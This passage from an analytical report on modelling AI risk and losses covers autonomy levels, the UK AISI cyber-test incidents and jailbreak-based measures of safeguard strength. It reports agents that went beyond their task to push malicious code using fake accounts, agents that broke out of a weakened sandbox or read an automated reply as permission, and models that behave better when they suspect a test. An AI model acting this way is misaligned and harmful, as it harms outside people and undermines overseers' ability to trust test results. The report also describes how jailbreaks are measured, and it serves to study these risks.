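Autonomy level does badly on both tests, but it has advantages. A modeller can find it out before any crash occurs, from the maker's description of the feature or by looking at the driver's seat. It also shows who can intervene, and therefore which other facts to collect. A modeller needs to know how closely drivers watch the road at Level 2, but at Level 4 this no longer matters and remote support staff become important. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes" in driverless cars.

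This makes autonomy level more useful for sorting systems than for measuring them. Road, speed and weather can serve as inputs to the damage function within each level.

Autonomy level also affects how losses cluster. Three Waymo cars made the same mistake at one road closure on the same day, probably because they run the same software. Human drivers make more mistakes, but their mistakes are mostly independent of each other.

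Much of this also applies to software agents, for which researchers have proposed autonomy scales. Incident counts for agents will mislead in the same way unless somebody records how many tasks the agents ran. Incidents on systems no agent touches can serve the same purpose as Cicchino's low-speed roads. If firms that let agents act unattended also have fewer of these incidents, their good record probably comes from something other than the agents' autonomy.

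The fall in harm at Level 4 is the finding least likely to transfer to software agents. It depends on companies and regulators keeping the driver in place until the system has performed well over many miles. A user can often let a software agent act without approval by changing a setting, however badly the agent performs, and an attacker can do so deliberately. Without a requirement that agents perform well first, unattended agents could easily do more harm than supervised ones, and we can't estimate how much more from the driving data.

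## Autonomy level: software agents in a UK security test

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the autonomy of software agents on five levels, defined by the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
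| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Can watch the agent or switch it off, but nothing else |

Like the SAE levels for cars, these levels describe who does what, not how well they do it. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the tools an agent can use. An agent that does calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy, but it can do little harm if its only tool is a calculator.

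Some organisations may nevertheless treat the level as a grade of risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones. Anyone who grades risk this way has to state which scale they are using, because several are in use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales, one of which puts collaboration between person and AI at level 3, whereas Feng and colleagues put it at level 2.

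Measuring the level is also harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of tasks with no help, then adding help until it passes. An agent that passes without help counts as level 5. They intend the level to be separate from capability, but how much help an agent needs depends on its capability, so this test would not separate the two.

### Autonomy and risk in everyday use

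The other approach is to observe how people use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning how much harm would follow if something went wrong. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

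Most groups scored low on risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Few groups scored high on both. An estimated 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when none was.

Two of the published groups scored 8.0 for autonomy but differed by about five points out of ten in risk. One consisted of routine checks that a computer system was working and scored 1.1 for risk. The other involved hidden code for stealing access keys and scored 6.0, though Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests. These groups come from the extremes of the data, so they can't be used to estimate a correlation, but they show that the autonomy score can be a poor guide to risk.

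The scores are a limited test of autonomy because Claude judged what could go wrong rather than what did. People may also give agents less autonomy where mistakes would do more harm, which would hide any tendency of autonomy to increase harm, as companies' caution does with driverless cars.

Scoring calls one at a time could also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Opening an account and proposing a change to a program are both ordinary actions, but an agent can combine them into an attack.

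### The July 2026 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on one of two simulated networks. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

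Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those runs, out of its 43. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35. The remaining five models had none in their 44 runs. AISI also counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, but most of the 19 came from one agent's sustained effort, so the number of runs is a better basis for comparison.

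The runs serve as a rough sufficiency test. All the agents worked without a person approving their steps, which puts them at or near level 5. All had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The agents had no instructions to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools. The rate of misbehaviour was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rates should have been similar if autonomy and access were enough to predict conduct. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

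The runs weren't fully independent, however. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so some agents started with more access than others. A mistake in some prompts also led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even with a correct prompt, but the faulty prompts could account for part of the gap between models if they were spread unevenly.

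The five models with no incidents may not be safer than Mythos 5. They had about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 28% of runs would still have a one in twenty chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

### Eight models in the same scenarios

AISI followed up with a much larger test, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. None of the models had real internet access, and their cyber filters were again off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

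| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
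| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Autonomy was the same throughout, so it explains none of this variation. If all eight models are equally common, the average rate of attempted delivery is 13.5%, which leaves a forecaster with 0.57 bits of uncertainty about whether a run will end in an attempt. Knowing which model is running reduces this uncertainty by 40%, to 0.34 bits. In the biology trial, knowing whether a novice had AI reduced uncertainty about the cell culture outcome by only 1.5%.

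Autonomy level therefore omits conduct, which a loss model needs to include. But conduct is hard to measure, as the last column of the table shows. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles and might not stop where the attack is easier. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

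A second experiment supports this reading of GPT-5.5's result. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the July task just before the agent submitted its malicious code, with the fake account and other preparations already in place. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack, and only Opus 5.5 never did. The six included GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which had almost never attempted a delivery in the other test. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, because the second experiment also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. Still, a model's conduct evidently depends on how far a harmful plan has already progressed, which a single rate can't show.

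The same six models often carried out attacks that, when asked separately, they said would harm real people. A safety test in which models only judge such actions could therefore miss this behaviour.

### What instructions change

Instructions had a large effect on misbehaviour at the same level of autonomy. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often and added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The model took unsanctioned actions in 26 of 50 runs without the line and 4 of 49 with it.

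In the replays of the July task, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of the agent's earlier work in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real outsider. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of edits. When they added a separate section that explicitly prohibited the attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

A prohibition worked far better than evidence of harm, although neither prohibition worked every time. Autonomy level is insufficient with respect to instructions as well as the model. Instructions are easier to include in a risk model, because a company can check what it told its own agents.

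### Whether capability explains the difference

The available scores suggest that differences in capability don't explain the variation in conduct, even though an attack takes skill. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are within four points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Lee's list of results. If Mythos 5.1 shares Fable 5.1's underlying model, as the 5.2 versions do, three models of similar capability attempted delivery in 7%, 0.3% and 32% of runs.

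The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra, but fell among the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5. A single line fitted to both developers' models would hide this difference, as it would hide the developer differences in the audit of safety scores.

Anthropic's own tests show a similar fall. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports how often models used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Capability rose as the rate fell, since Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which set a record on the index.

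### Models that suspect a test

The newer Anthropic models may have behaved better only because they recognised the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test, meaning a test of whether it acts as its developers intend, in just 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher rates in the later Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right.

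A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If a model suspects a test in a share q of runs, then

measured rate = q · (rate when it suspects) + (1 − q) · (rate when it does not)

Suppose that a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves in 10% of the other runs, testers will measure a rate of 1%. In real use, where the model might have little reason for suspicion, the rate could be close to 10%. (These figures are invented.)

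Suspicion can also bias the result upwards. A model may attack because it believes the victims are simulated, but behave better when it recognises real people. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a claim that the results of its own actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is therefore the hardest figure in the table to interpret. Souly and colleagues think this belief may have caused some of its behaviour, but they still find the behaviour concerning because the attacks would break the task's rules even in a simulation.

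A model's belief that it is in a simulation does not show that nobody can get hurt. In the July incident, Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent judged the website hosting the project to be real in its reasoning, yet it apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often relied on poor evidence for this conclusion, such as signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many human programmers do. All the errors they catalogued favoured continuing the attack. They also cite an OpenAI finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's real internal use.

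### Few events and uncertain exposure

All these results come from security challenges run with filters off, where the task is to break into something. Customers don't normally use models this way, and the filters might have stopped much of the behaviour. The 60% for Mythos 5 is a rate for one demanding kind of task, so it can't serve as the yearly frequency in a loss model. In the follow-up tests, Opus 5 was one of the models compared, but it also simulated the surroundings and classified the results, so any quirks in its judgement affect the whole table.

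Real incidents are too rare to fill the gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission. All four happened in security tests that one partner built, where a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet.

As with driverless cars, the rate depends on what counts as exposure. Anthropic first found three of the incidents among about 141,000 transcripts where it thought the model could have reached the internet, or one per 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in total, or one per 120 million. Most of these transcripts probably gave the model no chance to cause such harm, so the lower rate mainly reflects the wider search. A useful measure of exposure would count only runs in which an agent could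 have affected outsiders, which requires recording each agent's access.

### Autonomy as a condition for harm

Every agent in the July test worked unsupervised, so the runs can't show how harm changes between autonomy levels. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) varied the models' autonomy, among other factors, but they found no confirmed sabotage and so had no harm to compare.

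Even so, the cases suggest that autonomy works better as a condition for this kind of harm than as a graded measure of it. Even a badly behaved agent does little damage unless it has access to outsiders and nobody stops the action first. When both conditions hold, the damage depends on the model, its instructions and the target's defences, and knowing the autonomy level does little to help predict it.

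The difference between levels 4 and 5 illustrates this. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 60% of runs. If a careful approver lets through one attempt in twenty, harmful actions go ahead in 3% of runs. With an approver who accepts everything, they go ahead in 60%, the same as at level 5. Feng and colleagues make a related point when they consider an agent that can earn money alone similarly risky to one that needs only a simple approval to do so.

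How carefully people approve an agent's actions is therefore worth measuring separately. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped supervising it. Late interruptions are more useful for software, which is easy to check and undo, than they would be for an agent that had already sent a message to a stranger.

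Level 4 also requires a person who can approve the agent's actions. In the ten scenarios that Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues studied most closely, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older OpenAI models never asked. No person was there to answer, and an automated message told the agent to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, it treated this message as permission. The agent was therefore working at level 5, even though its requests resembled those of a level 4 agent.

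Testers could measure the effect of autonomy directly by giving several models the same tasks under three arrangements: a person reviews each action, a person approves every action without review, or no person is involved. If approval without review led to about as much harm as having no person, and review led to much less, a risk model would need to include whether someone reviews the actions but could leave out finer grades of autonomy.

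The result would apply only to harm the user doesn't intend, because a criminal who sets an agent to attack a company will approve the attack at any autonomy level. Autonomy mainly helps the criminal by letting one person run many attacks at once, which affects how often attacks happen more than how much damage each one does.

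## Safeguard strength: red-team effort in a misuse safety case

A criminal who uses an AI model for an attack will approve every step, so the model's autonomy level hardly restrains them, but its safeguards might. Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter questions and answers, and ban suspicious accounts. Providers and outside bodies test how well these safeguards work by using red teams, people who try to get harmful help from a model as a misuser would.

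### Requests answered, hours spent, dollars paid

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that a model answers on a fixed test, like the jailbreak test in the audit of safety scores. Such a test is cheap and easy to repeat. But its wording stays the same, whereas a misuser who is refused tries something else. It also doesn't measure whether the answers are useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the information may be wrong or too difficult for a novice.

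AISI measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The times varied widely, according to the report and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the AISI team's work.

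| Comparison | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different providers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies calls this a "pretty rough metric". It covers only what happens up to the discovery of a jailbreak, so it leaves out how long the jailbreak keeps working, how many harmful answers it yields, and how many other people learn of it.

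Cost is a third option. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit, so a regression that treated it as the true cost would understate the gap between the models. A single price also does not show whether the attacker pays once or again for each harmful answer, which heavily affects a loss estimate.

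### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn red-team results into expected yearly harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. This one concerns a hypothetical developer and a novice misuser, defined as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Only attempts lasting more than two weeks count.

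The developer asks specialists to write a set of requests that represents what such a novice would need. Red-team members then try to get the safeguarded model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each member's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

Banning accounts during this test would interrupt it constantly, so the developer measures bans separately. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account past the provider's identity checks. Whenever a member of the first team would have been banned, the developer adds that time to the member's total. Experts adjust the figure for illegal shortcuts that a red team can't take.

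The adjusted curves then go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Uplift is the harm the assistant adds:

uplift = R(safeguarded assistant) − R(no assistant)

Each R is an expected yearly harm:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for somebody who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and the success curve without AI. Tests of the unprotected model help them estimate the success curve with it. (The published formula for R without an assistant contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, which must be a misprint, given the definitions around it.)

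Safeguards enter through one more equation:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

A novice with an unprotected model makes Q requests per day, so r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same r requests take E(r) days longer, where E(r) comes from the red-team curves. The novice reaches the same chance of success later, so safeguards reduce harm only through the delay, during which some people give up.

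### Seven hours once, or seven hours every day

This invented example applies the equation to a red-team result of seven hours. A novice needs answers to 90 requests and makes three a day, which takes 30 days without safeguards. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and half of those still trying give up every 30 days. There are ten attempts a year, and each success does $100 million of damage. Without AI, 0.5% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $5 million a year.

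| When the novice has to spend seven hours | Delay (eight-hour days) | Share who finish | Yearly harm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 50% | $50 million | $45 million |
| Once | 0.9 | 49% | $49 million | $44 million |
| Before each day's requests | 26 | 27% | $27 million | $22 million |
| Before every request | 79 | 8% | $8 million | $3 million |

If a universal jailbreak keeps working, it takes the novice less than a day to find, which discourages almost nobody. Increasing the time needed to break the safeguard from ten minutes to seven hours, a difference that looks large in AISI's results, would then reduce the uplift by about 2%. If the provider finds and fixes each jailbreak within a day, the same increase would halve the uplift.

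Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours. They noticed that this schedule could distort the test, because a red-team member with a working jailbreak could rush through all the requests before the next update, while a real novice would have no use for so many answers at once. So in the test, the developer also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests.

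The number of hours needed to find the first universal jailbreak is therefore a poor input to the damage function. The whole curve E(r), which includes bans and updates, is much better, but AISI and FAR.AI have published figures only for its starting point.

### If the safeguards fail after release

Far more people can search for jailbreaks after a model's release than before it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice has one chance in 10,000 of finding a universal jailbreak in an hour of trying. A test equivalent to 100 novice hours would probably find nothing, but 100,000 users trying for an hour each would find about ten. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps its red team working after release, watches for jailbreaks that others publish, and promises to fix any dangerous weakness or restrict access within a month.

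To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, they simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to rise above the limit, so a one-month response would leave two months to spare. The rise is slow because each attempt takes a long time, and a novice who was halfway through when the jailbreak appeared would still have half the work left. They accept that a month would be too slow for a kind of harm that takes only days, and leave that case unsolved.

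The three months also depend on the assumption that a released jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. That is hard to believe for a jailbreak that makes the news. If attempts tripled, the harm would grow faster and reach the limit sooner.

### What the estimate assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false, though a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. Four of the assumptions are that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that attempts are independent of each other, and that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires. The other two are that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model, and that they make a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from making more.

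The most doubtful assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. An assistant that makes an attack much easier will probably tempt more people to try, and a reputation for strict safeguards may deter some. SaferAI's cybercrime models include the first effect by letting AI change the number of attackers. The assumption that attempts are independent matters less for expected harm, because the expected harm from each attempt adds up whether or not the attempts are linked, but it matters a great deal for the chance of a year of extreme harm.

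If a developer doubles each of five multiplied factors to be cautious, the estimate comes out 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such an evaluation would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A safety case needs only an upper limit, but an insurer who used the same figure as a best estimate would overcharge.

Murray and colleagues point out that safety cases are also hard to quantify because high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. Clymer and colleagues' case rests on about ten such claims. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, there would be only about a 60% chance that all ten were true.

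They describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. No one has compared its output with actual harm. It is still the nearest thing to a damage function that takes safeguard strength as its input, and it shows which other quantities an estimate needs.

### How much red teams differ

An efficiency test would need several teams to attack the same model with the same requests and access. AISI's published times compare models and kinds of request, so they don't show how much the time depends on which team does the testing.

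The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak could depend a lot on the red team. FAR.AI found none below $14,000, which would pay for 70 hours of expert time at an assumed $200 an hour. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation from July 2026, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing up to launch, and developed some within hours. But AISI had extensive "grey-box" access, which gave it some inside view of the system that ordinary users lack. Comparing the two results therefore cannot separate the effect of the team from the effect of access, and OpenAI may also have changed the safeguards between rounds.

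The rules of the test can also affect the measured effort. Clymer and colleagues let red-team members attempt requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest, while a real misuser needs particular answers at particular times. Tests can also differ in whether members know the correct answer in advance and whether they lose time for submitting a wrong one. Pay matters too, since a tester who owns shares in the developer has a reason not to find anything. A bored tester may stop looking.

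Smaller differences between models take more teams to detect. Suppose that the logarithm of the time to break a given model has a standard deviation of 1 across teams, so that about two thirds of teams fall within a factor of 2.7 of the typical time. One team per model would then be enough to detect a 40-fold difference, but detecting a twofold difference with the same confidence would take about 28 teams per model. AISI's largest gaps are therefore probably real, but break times of five and seven hours would be very weak evidence that one model is harder to break than the other.

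### What else matters once the effort is known

The uplift model makes harm depend on capability as well as safeguard strength. It needs a separate success curve for the unprotected assistant, because a jailbreak gives access only to what the assistant can do. Suppose that a weak model, even with no safeguards, would raise the success rate in the invented case from 0.5% to 0.6%. Its uplift would be $1 million a year, so better safeguards could save at most that much. If its safeguards took ten minutes to break, a ranking by safeguard strength would put it far below the strong model, whose safeguards took seven hours. Yet the strong model adds $44 million once its safeguards are broken for good.

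A modeller can't avoid this problem by using one measure as a proxy for the other. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Davies describes a slight upward trend, but attributes the large improvements to companies' investment in defences. The audit of safety scores found a similarly weak link.

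AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop the seven-hour attack, so expert hours overstate the risk from a novice working alone. But the ten-minute result came from a publicly known weakness, and a novice can copy a published jailbreak without understanding it. Clymer and colleagues choose red-team members who are more skilled than the novices they represent. This is sensible for assessing novices but gives no assurance about a well-funded gang.

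A red-team figure that leaves out bans misses the delay they can cause. Two models can take the same number of hours to break, but one provider lets a banned user return in a minute with a new email address, while the other asks for proof of identity, which takes longer to get around.

A single figure won't cover all harms, even for one model. The five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other requests came from the same system, because the company had concentrated its defences on biology. Jailbreaks that aren't universal can also be dangerous. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber requests led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. That model is one of the two that did best on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which counts universal jailbreaks.

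The figure can also go out of date before anyone uses it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times before release, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

### Open-weight models

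Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor requests, ban users or fix a jailbreak. AISI found that experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as poorly defended closed ones. In the uplift model, this means E(r) stays close to zero.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

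The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026 and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi's weights have been released since then, so the gap may have changed. Both figures also rest on benchmarks, which open-weight developers may train towards more aggressively than closed developers do.

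A lot of harm is still possible with a six-month lag. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

The lag before an open model catches up limits how much harm a closed model's safeguards can prevent. In the invented case, perfect safeguards on the strong model would prevent $45 million of harm a year. If an open model of equal ability arrived after three months, and misusers switched to it at once, the safeguards would have prevented only about $11 million in total. If it arrived after six and a half months, they would have prevented about $24 million. AISI calls this lag an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. A bank,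 for example, might have half a year to repair its software with the strong model before criminals can use an equally capable one to attack it.

Open models also complicate the baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already allow. If the available tools include an equally capable open model, a new closed model adds nothing to that ability, however weak its safeguards. That may be the right answer for a developer deciding whether to release the new model, but an insurer has to pay for the total harm whichever model the attacker used, so it needs to know the weakest safeguards on any model capable of the attack.

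### Comparing models of similar capability

Safeguard strength may still be useful despite these objections, since no measure in this field works alone. A modeller could first sort models by capability and attackers by skill, then use safeguard strength within each group, where it might separate the models better than any other measure. FAR.AI's four models were all leading systems, yet the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are an even clearer example because they are the same model with different safeguards.

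The reply is probably right about the kind of measure, but a wide spread in scores doesn't guarantee a wide spread in harm. In the invented case, four versions of the same model, used by the same novices, caused uplifts from $3 million to $45 million. Three of the versions had identical seven-hour safeguards but differed in how often the novice had to start again, so the useful number within a group is the delay per harmful answer, including delays from bans and updates.

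An experiment could test whether that number predicts real results. The biology trial gave novices models without filters. A follow-up could give several groups equally capable models with different safeguards, and ask each group to complete harmless tasks that the safeguards had been trained to block. Clymer and colleagues already suggest such harmless substitutes for red-team requests. If the groups with the longest delays per answer made the least progress, and adding the red-team hours didn't improve the prediction, a modeller could use the delay alone.
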